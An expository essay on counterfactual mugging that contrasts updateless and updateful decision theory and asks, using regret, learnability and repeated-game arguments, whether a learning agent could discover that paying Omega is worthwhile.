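# Learnability and paying in counterfactual mugging

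## The game and what it means to learn

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. A predictor, Omega, can work out how an agent would act in a given situation. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega explains the game to the agent and asks for $100. On heads, Omega works out what the agent would have done on tails, and gives the agent $10,000 if and only if the agent would have paid. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

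Someone planning for the game before the toss would want to be a payer, because payers collect $10,000 half the time. But the payment and the reward never happen in the same run of the game. An agent that pays sees $100 go and nothing come back, so an agent that forms its beliefs only from what happens to it may never find a reason to pay. Decision theory covers planning before the toss, while learning theory covers what an agent can find out by acting, using its own exact definitions. The two fields' requirements differ in this game.

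### The rules and the two verdicts

The game comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described a similar case in 2007, as a commenter on the post pointed out, and credited it to Joshua Von Korff.

Nesov designed the game to rule out the easy reasons for paying. Omega is honest, and the agent knows it. The deal happens only once, so paying builds no reputation. An agent who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing Omega, which would make paying cheaper than refusing, but this agent learns of the game too late. The coin is also deterministic, so there is no parallel quantum world where a copy of the agent gets the money. Any reason for paying must come from the reward the agent would have received if the coin had landed the other way.

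The payoffs look like this:

| | Tails | Heads | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The top-right figure is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so before the toss, paying is the much better plan. After tails, only the first column applies, where paying costs $100 and brings nothing.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible history of observations. In this game the agent has a choice after only one history, the one in which Omega asks, so the two rows of the table are the only policies apart from those that decide at random whether to pay. A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to hypotheses about the world before it observes anything. Here the prior is one half for heads and one half for tails.

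An *updateful* agent chooses each act using probabilities that it has revised on everything it has observed. Omega asks for money only on tails, so once Omega has asked, the probability of tails by Bayes' rule is (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1. The agent compares −$100 with $0 and refuses. According to the reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents that follow either of the two standard theories of choice behave this way. Causal decision theory picks the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory picks the act that would be the best news. Agents following either theory would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had raised the matter beforehand.

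An *updateless* agent picks the policy that is best by its prior and then follows it, whatever it later observes. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it does what the policy prescribes for tails, which is to pay, without reconsidering the policy.

The updateless approach goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, published in August 2009, five months after Nesov's post. The name "updateless decision theory", or UDT, came later, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai pictures the agent as a program that receives a string of memories and sense data and must return an output. Before answering, the agent works out what would follow from each possible output in every world it cares about, including worlds in which a predictor is modelling it. It continues to consider worlds that its observations seem to exclude.

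Counterfactual mugging is Dai's first worked example. Dai swaps Nesov's heads and tails, but the numbers here follow Nesov. If the agent starts with $100 and values every dollar equally, a payer ends with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, while a refuser ends with $100 either way. The payer averages $5,050 and the refuser $100, the same gap of $4,950. Dai allows Omega to be fallible, as long as choosing to pay makes Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment. At these stakes, the increase must be more than one percentage point, since one per cent of $10,000 is the $100 at risk.

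*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a refined version of the theory in which the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before any input arrives, then keeps the best one. When an input arrives, the agent looks up the corresponding output. The input only determines which output the agent looks up, so everything that could favour one policy over another must already be in the prior.

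Commenters under Nesov's post quickly took both sides. One argued that if Omega turned up to say "you would have refused, so you get nothing", you would wish you had been the sort of person who pays. Another answered that the coin has already landed and no second game will make up for the loss. Both calculate correctly, but the first averages over the probabilities from before the observation and the second over those from after it.

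### Regret and learnable classes

Learning theory starts with an agent that does not know which world it is in. In each round, the agent takes an act, then receives an observation and a reward, which for convenience lies between 0 and 1. The sequence of acts and observations so far is its history. The agent begins with a class of hypotheses about which world it is in. Each hypothesis is a function that takes a history and an act and returns probabilities for the next observation. Such a function cannot represent a world that reacts to what the agent would have done in some other history.

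The measure of success is *regret*, the shortfall between what a policy earns in a given world and what the best policy for that world would earn. Write V(π, w) for the average total reward of policy π in world w. Then

regret of π in w = (the largest V(π′, w) that any policy π′ achieves) − V(π, w).

If the world works as Nesov describes, and we measure regret in expected dollars before the toss, refusing Omega has a regret of $4,950 and paying has a regret of zero.

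An agent that has to learn will make mistakes early on, so it can't be expected to have zero regret. The usual requirement is that these mistakes become negligible over a long enough run, and there are two versions of it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed horizon of T rounds and requires the average regret per round to go to 0 as T grows. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2019) uses the other version, which has no final round. A reward n rounds ahead is weighted by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying the whole sum by 1 − γ makes it a weighted average. An agent with γ = 0.99 cares about roughly the next hundred rounds, and one with γ = 0.999 cares about roughly the next thousand. This version requires regret to go to 0 as γ approaches 1.

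Letting γ approach 1 keeps the test tied to what the agent is trying to get. The alternative is to hold γ fixed and look at what the agent does very late in its life. But as Kosoy points out in a comment under Lukas Finnveden's post *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), if an agent mostly cares about the next thousand years, its success a million years from now hardly matters.

A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if a single way of acting makes average regret vanish in this sense whichever hypothesis in the class is true. The agent may use a different policy for each horizon or each value of γ, so it may explore for longer when it has more time ahead, but its choice of policy can't depend on which hypothesis is true, because it doesn't know that.

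The simplest example has two levers. In one world the left lever gives a reward of 1 every time and the right lever gives 0, and in the other world the levers are swapped. The agent tries the left lever once and from then on pulls whichever lever gives the reward. It loses at most one round's reward in either world, so over T rounds its average regret is at most 1/T, and the class is learnable. If the rewards are random, learning takes longer but a similar strategy works. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that mostly pulls the lever with the best record and keeps trying the others, but less and less often. By the law of large numbers, each lever's average observed reward approaches its true average, so the agent learns which lever is best.

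The prior matters less when a class is learnable. If the class is also countable and the prior gives every hypothesis in it some weight, the policies that are optimal under that prior learn the class. So two agents with very different priors over the same levers will both eventually do nearly as well as anyone could.

### Traps

The lever example works because a wrong pull costs one round. Change that and the result collapses.

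An agent is in one of two worlds, each with two buttons. In the first, pressing left sends the agent to Heaven, where it gets a reward of 1 in every round, and pressing right sends it to Hell, where it gets 0 in every round, whatever it does. In the second world the buttons are swapped. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it has pressed a button, and after that its actions don't affect its reward. If it presses left with probability p, its regret over T rounds is (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These add up to T, so regret is at least T/2 in at least one of the worlds. Average regret per round in that world is at least one half, however long the horizon, so the class is not learnable.

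The example is standard. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, takes it from a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, state the same bound differently. If each button is equally likely to be the good one, no algorithm has an expected regret below T/2, even when it knows everything else about the problem.

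Hell is a *trap*, which Kosoy defines as a state that makes regret grow in proportion to time once the agent reaches it. The word also refers to the irreversible act that leads to such a state. Kosoy notes that algorithms which achieve low regret on broad classes by exploring at random will eventually fall into every trap they encounter.

Learnability is a property of the whole class of hypotheses, not of any single world. A class containing only one of the two button worlds is trivially learnable, because the best policy is to press the button that is right for that world. What each hypothesis includes also matters. If a coin toss within one world decided which button was good, there would be only one hypothesis, and its best policy could only guess, so guessing would have zero regret. Similarly, if a hypothesis includes Omega's coin toss, its best policy is to pay, but if "the coin landed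 tails" is a hypothesis by itself, its best policy is to refuse.

When a class of environments contains a trap, the effect of the prior never fades. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) gives an example where the prior assigns probability 0.4 to the world where left is Heaven and 0.6 to the opposite world. The best policy under that prior is to press right. If the less likely world is the true one, the agent spends eternity in Hell, even though it discovers its mistake at once.

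Learning theorists deal with traps by adding assumptions. Many assume that the agent can recover from any error, or that the world resets at intervals. Kosoy instead lets the agent hand some of its choices to an advisor who never enters traps, and Plaut and colleagues use a mentor in much the same role. A less obvious method is to judge the agent only on how well it does from its current position. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell succeeds by this standard, because no available act is better than any other. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true, illustrates the difference between this standard and regret. Leike and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, show that its value approaches the optimum in any countable class of environments,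 but they need to assume recoverability to prove a similar result for regret.

Those two measures also give different results for Omega's game. An agent that refuses to pay has done as well as possible when judged from its position after tails, but judged from the start of the game, it gives up $4,950 on average. By the strict definition of regret, the updateless agent is therefore right about which policy is best in Nesov's world. This leaves open whether an agent that began in ignorance could ever learn that it lives there.

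### How the agent knows the game

Every calculation so far takes the rules as given. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), an early follow-up to Nesov's post, discusses where the 0.5s come from. The agent has them because Omega told it the coin was fair.

In the thread under Finnveden's post, Kosoy turned this into a general complaint. Kosoy argues that decision theorists treat learning a model of the world and deciding with it as separate problems, then work only on deciding. Kosoy objects that a type of model means little without a method for learning models of that type, and writes, "Realistic agents have to learn everything they know." Kosoy considered counterfactual mugging an especially awkward case, since it is unclear how any agent could learn from observation that Omega responds to a branch that never happened.

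Abram Demski, who is much more sympathetic to updateless choice, agreed in reply that the two problems belong together, and later raised the same point against UDT itself. Demski (2024) observes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that people who apply the theory to a problem simply give the agent a prior that matches the problem's description. In counterfactual mugging, they must first reconstruct that prior, because the description begins after the coin has landed tails and the prior has to give heads an even chance. A realistic agent has already been learning for some time and has enough evidence to be confident that it is playing this game, so Demski asks, "How did the agent get the correct prior?"

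Demski finds a hint of the answer in the backstories that people attach to a related puzzle, Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor called Omega has put money in a box only if it expects you to take that box and leave another. People often add that Omega has done this many times, that the cases are well documented, and that nobody has ever known Omega to be wrong. Demski takes these details more seriously than most readers do, because they describe how someone could have come to believe the rules. In Newcomb's problem such a record is easy to imagine, because it would list what each person took and what was in the box. A record for a single round of counterfactual mugging would have to list, next to each person who received $10,000 on heads, what that person would have done on tails, which nobody observed.

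## Why experience cannot show that paying is worthwhile

Without such a record, Omega could be running the game in quite different ways, and the agent would see no difference when it has to choose.

### Three Omegas

In each of three example worlds, Omega tosses a fair coin, and on tails it gives the same speech and asks for $100. The worlds differ only in what Omega does on heads. The *honest Omega* gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid, as the speech promises. The *idle Omega* gives nothing to anyone. The *contrary Omega* gives $10,000 to an agent that would have refused, and nothing to an agent that would have paid.

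| | Tails, agent pays | Tails, agent refuses | Heads, agent would have paid | Heads, agent would have refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −$100 | $0 | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Idle | −$100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Contrary | −$100 | $0 | $0 | +$10,000 |

A commenter on Nesov's original post, *Counterfactual Mugging*, proposed a forerunner of the contrary Omega called "No-mega", who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. One reply was that once Omega has appeared to you, you can be almost sure that Omega exists, while No-mega is as improbable as before. That is a fair answer to No-mega, a separate being who has not appeared, but not to the contrary Omega, who appears on tails just as the honest Omega does and says the same things.

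Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest, which excludes the idle and contrary Omegas, since both lie. The argument against learning must omit this stipulation, because an agent that starts out ignorant would have to learn that Omega is honest.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises.

1. An agent can find out which of several worlds it is in only from observations that are more probable in some of those worlds than in others.
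2. The agent has a choice only on tails, and everything it can observe on tails is equally probable whether Omega is honest, idle or contrary.
3. Paying is the best policy if Omega is honest, and refusing is the best policy if Omega is idle or contrary.
4. No single policy comes close to the best in all three worlds.

If all four conditions hold, the agent can't learn the right policy, and nothing that happens to it on tails can show that paying is worthwhile.

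The first premise is Bayes' rule. To get the revised odds between two worlds, the agent multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation in one world divided by its probability in the other. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change. The rule isn't specific to Omega, but "observations" must include everything the agent ever takes in, including what other people tell it.

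The second premise can be checked against the first two columns of the table, which are the same in every row. Suppose the agent initially thinks the honest Omega is twice as likely as the contrary one. In both worlds, tails comes up half the time and Omega always gives the speech on tails, so the likelihood ratio is (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1) = 1 and the odds stay at two to one. The agent then pays and loses $100, which was certain to happen in both worlds, so the ratio is 1 again. Refusing would also have left the odds unchanged.

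A liar may be less likely to give such a specific speech, which would be a reason to assign less prior probability to liars who give it. But this does not help distinguish the honest Omega from the liars who do give the speech.

The two heads columns do provide evidence about Omega. An agent that knows it would have paid can rule out both the idle and the contrary Omega if it receives $10,000. If it receives nothing, it can rule out the honest Omega but can't tell the other two apart. However, the agent gets this evidence only on heads, when it has nothing to decide, and a single play includes no later decision that the evidence could inform. The second premise therefore depends on the agent being unable to carry what it learns on heads into a later round on tails, which is why repeating the game is the first remedy people suggest.

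The third premise follows from arithmetic. Averaged over the coin toss, paying gains $4,950 if Omega is honest and loses $50 if Omega is idle. If Omega is contrary, paying loses the same $50 and also forfeits the reward for refusing. The fourth premise is harder to establish, because an agent that can't tell which world it is in might still find a policy that does tolerably well in all of them.

### What the best compromise costs

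The calculation that follows does not come from the literature, but it needs only the definition of regret and the payoffs in the table.

Suppose the agent pays with probability p when Omega asks. Omega can work out p and rewards in proportion, so on heads the honest Omega gives $10,000 × p and the contrary Omega gives $10,000 × (1 − p). If Omega could also foresee how the agent's randomising would turn out, and gave all or nothing accordingly, the averages would be the same. Before the toss, the policy has these values in dollars:

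- Honest: 0.5 × 10,000p − 0.5 × 100p = 4,950p
- Idle: −0.5 × 100p = −50p
- Contrary: 0.5 × 10,000(1 − p) − 0.5 × 100p = 5,000 − 5,050p

The highest possible value is $4,950 with the honest Omega, $0 with the idle one and $5,000 with the contrary one. Subtracting the values above gives regrets of 4,950(1 − p), 50p and 5,050p respectively.

| Regret | p = 0 | p = 0.495 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
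| Honest | $4,950 | $2,499.75 | $49.50 | $0 |
| Idle | $0 | $24.75 | $49.50 | $50 |
| Contrary | $0 | $2,499.75 | $4,999.50 | $5,050 |

Raising p lowers regret with the honest Omega and raises it with the contrary one. The larger of the two regrets is therefore smallest when they are equal. Solving 4,950(1 − p) = 5,050p gives p = 0.495, where regret is just under $2,500 with either Omega. Even an agent that hedges optimally therefore gives up about half of what it could have gained.

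An agent that maximises expected value under a definite prior does not need to hedge in this way. Under any prior over the three worlds, the policy's average value is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, or is the same for every p. The prior therefore determines whether the agent pays or refuses, and nothing the agent sees on tails will correct a bad prior.

All this concerns one play, but learnability is a claim about the long run. If Omega appears once in a life of T rounds, a loss of $2,500 averages $2,500/T per round. This average approaches zero as T grows, so the loss does not affect the usual test for learning. For learnability to fail, the stakes must grow in proportion to the agent's lifetime.

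Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a version of the game in which Omega comes back every week but uses the same coin toss each time. If the coin landed tails, Omega asks for $100 every week forever. If it landed heads, Omega simulates the tails branch and gives the agent $10,000 for every week in which the simulated agent pays. An agent in the tails branch therefore plays many rounds but never sees heads.

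Adding the idle and contrary Omegas to Demski's version gives a proof much like the one for the buttons that lead to Heaven and Hell. Let p now be the agent's average weekly probability of paying over T weeks. The agent may change its behaviour over time, but it sees the same thing on tails in every world, so p is also the same in every world. Its total regret is 4,950(1 − p)T with the honest Omega and 5,050pT with the contrary one. At least one of these is at least 2,499.75T, so the class is not learnable, because average regret stays at about $2,500 a week or more in one of the worlds, however long the agent lives.

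Without the contrary Omega, an agent that pays with probability p has a regret of $4,950(1 − p) if Omega is honest and $50p if Omega is idle. The two are equal at p = 0.99, where each is $49.50. An agent that always pays has no regret if Omega is honest and a regret of $50 if Omega is idle.

By the strict definition, even this smaller class is not learnable, since in Demski's weekly version the average regret in one of the two worlds never falls below $49.50. The agent also still can't tell an honest Omega from an idle one on tails, because the likelihood ratio between them is still 1. But this now matters little, because refusing an honest Omega loses 99 times as much as paying an idle one. The agent can pay and accept the small loss if Omega is idle.

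The argument reaches its formal conclusion without the contrary Omega, but nearly all of its practical force depends on including it. With the contrary Omega in the class, the unavoidable loss is about 50 times larger, and paying is no longer the safe choice. The obvious objection from someone who wants the agent to pay is that contrary Omegas are far-fetched. A reply in the thread *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* makes this point, arguing that an agent with a broad prior pays because muggers are likelier to exist than anti-muggers. That may well be true, but an agent on tails can get this judgement only from its prior.

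### Four separate obstacles

A learning agent's inability to tell the three Omegas apart is only part of what keeps it from paying. Discussions of the game often conflate four obstacles, each of which can remain when the other three are removed.

The simplest reason is that there is only one play. In Nesov's game the agent knows that it will never see Omega again, so even a perfectly informative play would come too late to help. The same problem arises without a predictor. An agent that gets a single pull at one of two unfamiliar levers can't learn which lever is better, and it has no second pull in which to use what it learned from the first.

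Another reason is that the reward never appears in the branch where the agent pays. Adding more rounds does not by itself fix this, as Demski's weekly version shows. LessWrong's reference page *Counterfactual Mugging* contrasts the problem with Newcomb's problem, where an agent that chooses updatelessly gets a better result in the situation it is actually in. In counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to other possible versions of the agent.

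It can be reasonable to keep paying for a benefit one never sees. Someone who sends money every month to a relative who never writes back sees only the cost, but the relative does receive the money, and the sender can have good reason to believe so. Omega's game is harder because nobody receives the $10,000 after tails, so even better observation could not reveal a benefit anywhere in the agent's world.

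The remaining two obstacles are inside the agent. One is the form of its hypotheses, which in the standard setting predict the next observation from the history and the act alone. When the coin has just landed heads, the agent has no decision to make, so a payer and a refuser have the same history and take the same (empty) act. A standard hypothesis must therefore give both the same probability of receiving $10,000 next. But the honest Omega gives the money to the payer with probability 1 and to the refuser with probability 0, so no standard hypothesis can describe it.

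The agent can still find a standard hypothesis that fits everything it sees. A committed payer, who receives money on heads, can believe that heads always brings $10,000, and a committed refuser, who receives nothing, can believe that heads never does. Under either belief, paying on tails has no effect on what happens on heads, so the best policy is to refuse. Even a payer who has received the money many times could therefore conclude that paying on tails is a waste.

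Kosoy identified this problem in 2019, in the thread under Finnveden's post. According to Kosoy, the assumption that Omega's response depends on a counterfactual world "is not in the space of models at all". These are the models used in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. In such a model, past acts and observations cause the present observation, but nothing in the model causes the acts, because the agent sets them to whatever it wants. The model therefore cannot represent a predictor that responds to how the agent would choose in some other history.

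Learning agents can still handle some problems that involve predictors. In Kosoy's first example in the thread, a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, any reinforcement learning algorithm ends up taking only one box because that brings the money. The agent comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to be there. This belief is physically wrong, but it fits every observation and leads to the right act.

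A harder example is XOR blackmail, in which a predictor sends a demand for money only if exactly one of two things is true: the agent's house has termites, or the agent will pay. Everyone who receives the demand and pays has no termites, so paying can seem to get rid of them. For this case, Kosoy uses incomplete hypotheses, which fix some probabilities and leave others open. The agent judges each hypothesis by the payoff it guarantees.

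Suppose termites strike at a rate of r per round and each strike costs c. One incomplete hypothesis is that they strike at that rate whatever the agent does, which guarantees an agent that refuses to pay an average of −rc per round. Another is that paying prevents termites. The agent's observations never contradict this second hypothesis, but it guarantees only −c per round, because it leaves open whether the agent will receive a demand to pay. The agent therefore learns to average at least −rc per round, which requires refusing the blackmail.

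In both examples, a regularity in the agent's own history is enough to support the right act. In repeated Newcomb, money follows one-boxing, and in XOR blackmail, the rate of termites stays steady. Kosoy holds that incomplete hypotheses fail in counterfactual mugging because the fact that matters about Omega is a link between what happens in one branch and what the agent would do in another, not a regularity in the agent's history.

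Kosoy also describes an intermediate case, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor responds to the agent's probability of taking one box. An agent would find this hard to discover from experience, for reasons similar to those in counterfactual mugging. Kosoy expects that an incomplete hypothesis could still capture it, but that the hypothesis would be complicated and difficult to learn. By March 2021 Kosoy had become more optimistic about counterfactual mugging as well, and said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning built on incomplete hypotheses, handles it.

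Many practical algorithms use no explicit hypotheses about the world but have a related difficulty. A value-based learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from each act in each situation and favours the act with the highest estimate. In Omega's game, its estimates on tails settle at −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, because any $10,000 arrives on heads and the learner credits it to that situation. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies learners of this type in worlds that respond to the agent's policy. Such learners can find the best policy in ordinary environments, but they do not in general find it in these worlds.

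The last obstacle would remain even if the agent knew everything. An updateful agent that is certain that Omega is honest, the coin was fair and Omega predicts perfectly will still refuse to pay once it has seen tails. The agent lacks a reason to give weight to a branch that it knows did not happen, and more information about Omega can't provide one.

### Learning about Omega from other people

In the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*, a commenter playing Omega announced that a coin had come up tails and asked every reader for $100. One reader answered, "I don't believe you." Another pointed out that the commenter had omitted the condition that readers have good reason to believe everything Omega says.

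In ordinary life people acquire reasons of that kind without going through an event themselves, by watching what happens to others or relying on someone who has proved trustworthy. The argument against learning restricts the agent to what it sees on tails, which looks artificial because an agent might know all about Omega before meeting it. In the same comments, one contributor suggested imagining a world where Omega is familiar and people have long seen it keep promises of this sort.

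Evidence from other people's outcomes can be strong if the record shows what they would have done as well as what they received. Suppose Omega predicts correctly nine times out of ten, and the agent has a friend known to be a firm payer. The coin lands heads, and the friend receives $10,000. If Omega is honest, the probability of this payment was 0.9. If Omega is contrary, it was 0.1, because Omega would have had to mistake the friend for a refuser. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9. Three such friends, with independent predictions, give a ratio of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, so an agent that began with even odds would be very confident that Omega is honest.

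The weak point is how anyone knows that the friend is a firm payer. If people have seen the friend pay on other occasions, the evidence depends on repetition, and if the friend signed a binding promise, it depends on advance commitment. The agent might instead be able to inspect how Omega works, for instance by reading the program that decides whom to reward. Or it might rely on Omega's honesty in matters that people can check. That requires an inductive step, because a predictor that lied only about what it would have done on heads would leave the same record. Most people would take that step without much worry, and they would probably be right to, but the conclusion would then depend partly on the prior again.

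Testimony can remedy ignorance only for an agent whose hypotheses allow the world to depend on its policy. If all its hypotheses have the standard form, the agent can learn to predict that people will say "Omega rewards payers", but none of its hypotheses can represent that claim as a fact about its own payoffs.

Suppose the testimony is so good that the agent is certain it has met the honest Omega. The second premise of the argument no longer applies, because the agent's evidence now goes beyond what it sees on tails. The agent can tell the three Omegas apart, so the regret calculation no longer applies either. An updateful agent still refuses, like any fully informed updateful agent, because once it has seen tails it gives no weight to what Omega would have done on heads, even if testimony establishes what that is.

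A last calculation, again not from the literature, shows that the two kinds of agent value the same information differently. Suppose the honest and contrary Omegas are equally likely, and before the toss the agent receives a report on which one it faces. The report is right 90% of the time, and Omega takes it into account when predicting the agent. Without the report, the best policy is always to refuse, which is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $5,000 = $2,500. With it, the agent can pay when the report indicates the honest Omega and refuse otherwise. This is worth 0.9 × $4,950 = $4,455 if Omega is honest and 0.9 × $5,000 − 0.1 × $50 = $4,495 if Omega is contrary, for an average of $4,475. An agent choosing its policy before the toss should therefore be willing to spend up to $1,975 on the report, but an updateful agent deciding after tails should spend nothing on it, because refusing is the better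 act whichever Omega it has met.

An updateless agent can use a trustworthy report about Omega, but even it can't always rely on one. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that strong evidence about which problem the agent faces determines what UDT does only if the prior contains nothing else that would sway the choice. For example, a separate No-mega could reward people for refusing an Omega that everyone knows to be honest.

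## Repeated games and advance commitment

The obvious way to let an agent learn about Omega is to repeat the game. Nesov excluded this in *Counterfactual Mugging* by stipulating that the deal is unique, so the repeated game is strictly a different game. Repetition also works only for some kinds of learner, and only if Omega keeps tossing new coins.

### A fresh coin every round

Suppose Omega tosses a new fair coin in every round and otherwise follows Nesov's rules. The agent sees heads about half the time, so both the payments and the rewards appear in its own history, but it still has to work out that the two are connected.

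Before each toss, let the agent draw at random whether to be a payer or a refuser for that round, and let Omega see the draw. Eight rounds might go like this:

| Round | Drawn policy | Coin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payer | Heads | +$10,000 |
| 2 | Refuser | Tails | $0 |
| 3 | Payer | Tails | −$100 |
| 4 | Refuser | Heads | $0 |
| 5 | Payer | Heads | +$10,000 |
| 6 | Refuser | Tails | $0 |
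| 7 | Payer | Tails | −$100 |
| 8 | Refuser | Heads | $0 |

After the coin lands, an act-level learner averages the rewards for each act in each situation. On tails, paying brought −$100 both times and refusing brought $0 both times. The two rewards of $10,000 came on heads, when the agent had nothing to decide, so the learner credits them to heads, which it values at $5,000 a round. Paying therefore scores lower than refusing, and the learner stops paying. It then stops receiving money on heads, but its scores don't show that this happened because it stopped paying.

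A policy-level learner keeps separate scores for being a payer and being a refuser, each based on whole rounds. Its four rounds as a payer brought in $19,800, an average of $4,950, and its four rounds as a refuser brought in nothing. It therefore concludes that paying is better, although the act-level learner drew the opposite conclusion from the same history.

Real coins won't split so evenly, but the policy-level learner doesn't need many rounds. In each round, a payer's result is $5,050 above or below the mean of $4,950, so the standard deviation is $5,050. After ten rounds of paying, the standard error of the mean is $5,050/√10, or about $1,600, which puts the mean about three standard errors above zero. One reward of $10,000 outweighs nine payments of $100, so the payer's total is negative, and the learner misled, only if all ten coins land tails, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. These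 figures don't appear in any source, but they follow from Nesov's payoffs.

This learner can also tell the honest, idle and contrary Omegas apart. With the idle Omega, payers average −$50 and refusers $0. With the contrary Omega, payers average −$50 and refusers $5,000. Suppose the agent lives for 2²⁰ rounds, about a million, and tries each policy for 20 rounds before keeping the one that did better. The trials cost at most 20 × $5,050 in regret. The chance of keeping the worse policy is at most 1 in 2²⁰, which adds at most $5,050 to the agent's expected lifetime regret. The total is about ten cents a round. A longer life allows more trials and brings the average regret closer to zero, so with fresh coins the three Omegas form a learnable class.

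### Why the draw has to come before the toss

Many learning algorithms explore at the moment they act. In Omega's game, such an algorithm randomly chooses whether to experiment only after Omega has asked for the money. If the coin lands heads, Omega never asks, so the algorithm never makes that choice. It may receive $10,000, but it has no record of whether its policy in that round was to pay or refuse, so it can't attribute the money to either policy. An agent that makes the random choice before the toss has that record however the coin lands.

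Omega must also be able to see the result of the draw. In the thread under Finnveden's post, Kosoy notes that a perfect predictor requires either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits. If Omega instead knows only the probability p that the agent draws "payer", and pays $10,000 × p on heads whatever the agent drew, then rounds as a payer average $5,000p − $50 and rounds as a refuser average $5,000p. Even a learner that scores whole rounds finds refusing better by $50 at every value of p. If it follows its scores, p falls to zero and the rewards disappear.

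Such a learner can recover by choosing p directly. It can hold p at one value for a long stretch of rounds, change it for the next stretch, and compare the average payoffs. The average is $4,950 a round at p = 1 and $0 at p = 0.

A perfect predictor can sometimes prevent an agent from carrying out an experiment. An Alignment Forum post on *stuck exploration* describes this in a repeated version of Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues the agent from the desert only if the driver predicts that the agent will pay on reaching town. If the agent resolves not to pay the next time it is in town, the driver leaves it in the desert, so it never gets to test not paying or see the result.

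Omega's game does not have this problem, because a coin decides whether Omega asks, and the prediction does not affect the coin. If the agent resolves to do something different on the next tails, it will wait two rounds on average for the chance. While the agent is resolved to pay, the honest Omega also gives it $10,000 each time the coin lands heads.

### When Omega goes by the agent's record

So far Omega has known what the agent would do in the current round. A weaker Omega might rely on the agent's record instead, for instance by giving $10,000 on heads if and only if the agent paid the last time it was asked. Paying then builds a reputation that can earn the agent money in later rounds.

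According to LessWrong's reference page on counterfactual mugging, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that someone who faces the problem repeatedly should pay to improve the chance of getting $10,000 in the next round. The page adds that causal decision theory seems to give the same answer. It also reports his view that most people say yes once they picture Omega as a part of the environment that keeps making such offers.

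The investment is a very good one. After the agent pays, every heads before the next tails brings $10,000. With a discount factor of γ, those rewards are worth

$10,000 × (γ/2 + γ²/4 + γ³/8 + …) = $10,000 × γ/(2 − γ).

This exceeds the $100 cost whenever γ is above about 0.02, so refusing makes sense only if the agent values the next round at less than about a fiftieth of the present one.

An act-level learner can discover this too, provided it counts future rewards and remembers its last answer. Omega now responds only to things in the agent's past, so a standard hypothesis, which predicts the next observation from the history and the act, can describe Omega. Kosoy makes the same distinction in the thread under Finnveden's post, for a repeated Newcomb's problem with a predictor much weaker than the agent. The agent learns to take one box if the predictor learns from its past choices, but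 Kosoy expects it to learn to take both if the predictor only analyses its source code.

Reputation makes paying easy to justify by changing the agent's reason for paying. If Omega keeps records, an agent can pay to protect its reputation while giving no weight to the branch that didn't happen.

### Learning acts when the world responds to policies

Bell and colleagues study act-level learning in general. In their model, which they call a Newcomblike decision process, rewards and the next state can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on its current state and act. The agent estimates the total discounted reward that will follow each act, and over time it more and more reliably takes the act with the highest estimate.

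Their main result uses ratifiability, a notion from philosophical decision theory. For a policy π, q_π(a | s) is the true expected discounted reward from taking act a in state s when the world responds to π and the agent follows π afterwards. The policy is *strongly ratifiable* if, in every relevant state, each act the agent might take under π has the highest value of q_π, so an agent following π has no better act available.

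Bell and colleagues study learners that become greedy in the long run and whose estimates become accurate for whatever policy they settle on. They prove that such a learner can settle only on a policy that is strongly ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the agent's probability of taking one box. The best policy is to always take one box, but the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both.

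Although Newcomb's problem is their main illustration, the model also covers the fresh-coin game. It needs two states, tails and heads, each with probability one half in the next round whatever the agent does. On heads, the honest Omega's reward is $10,000 multiplied by the probability that π pays on tails, and the model permits this because a reward in one state may depend on what the policy does in another. If V is the expected discounted value of all later rounds under π, then

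- q_π(pay | tails) = −100 + γV
- q_π(refuse | tails) = 0 + γV

V is the same in both lines because a single act doesn't change the policy that Omega responds to. Refusing is therefore $100 better under every policy, including always paying, so always refusing is the only strongly ratifiable policy. A learner of this kind can't settle on paying, however long the game lasts.

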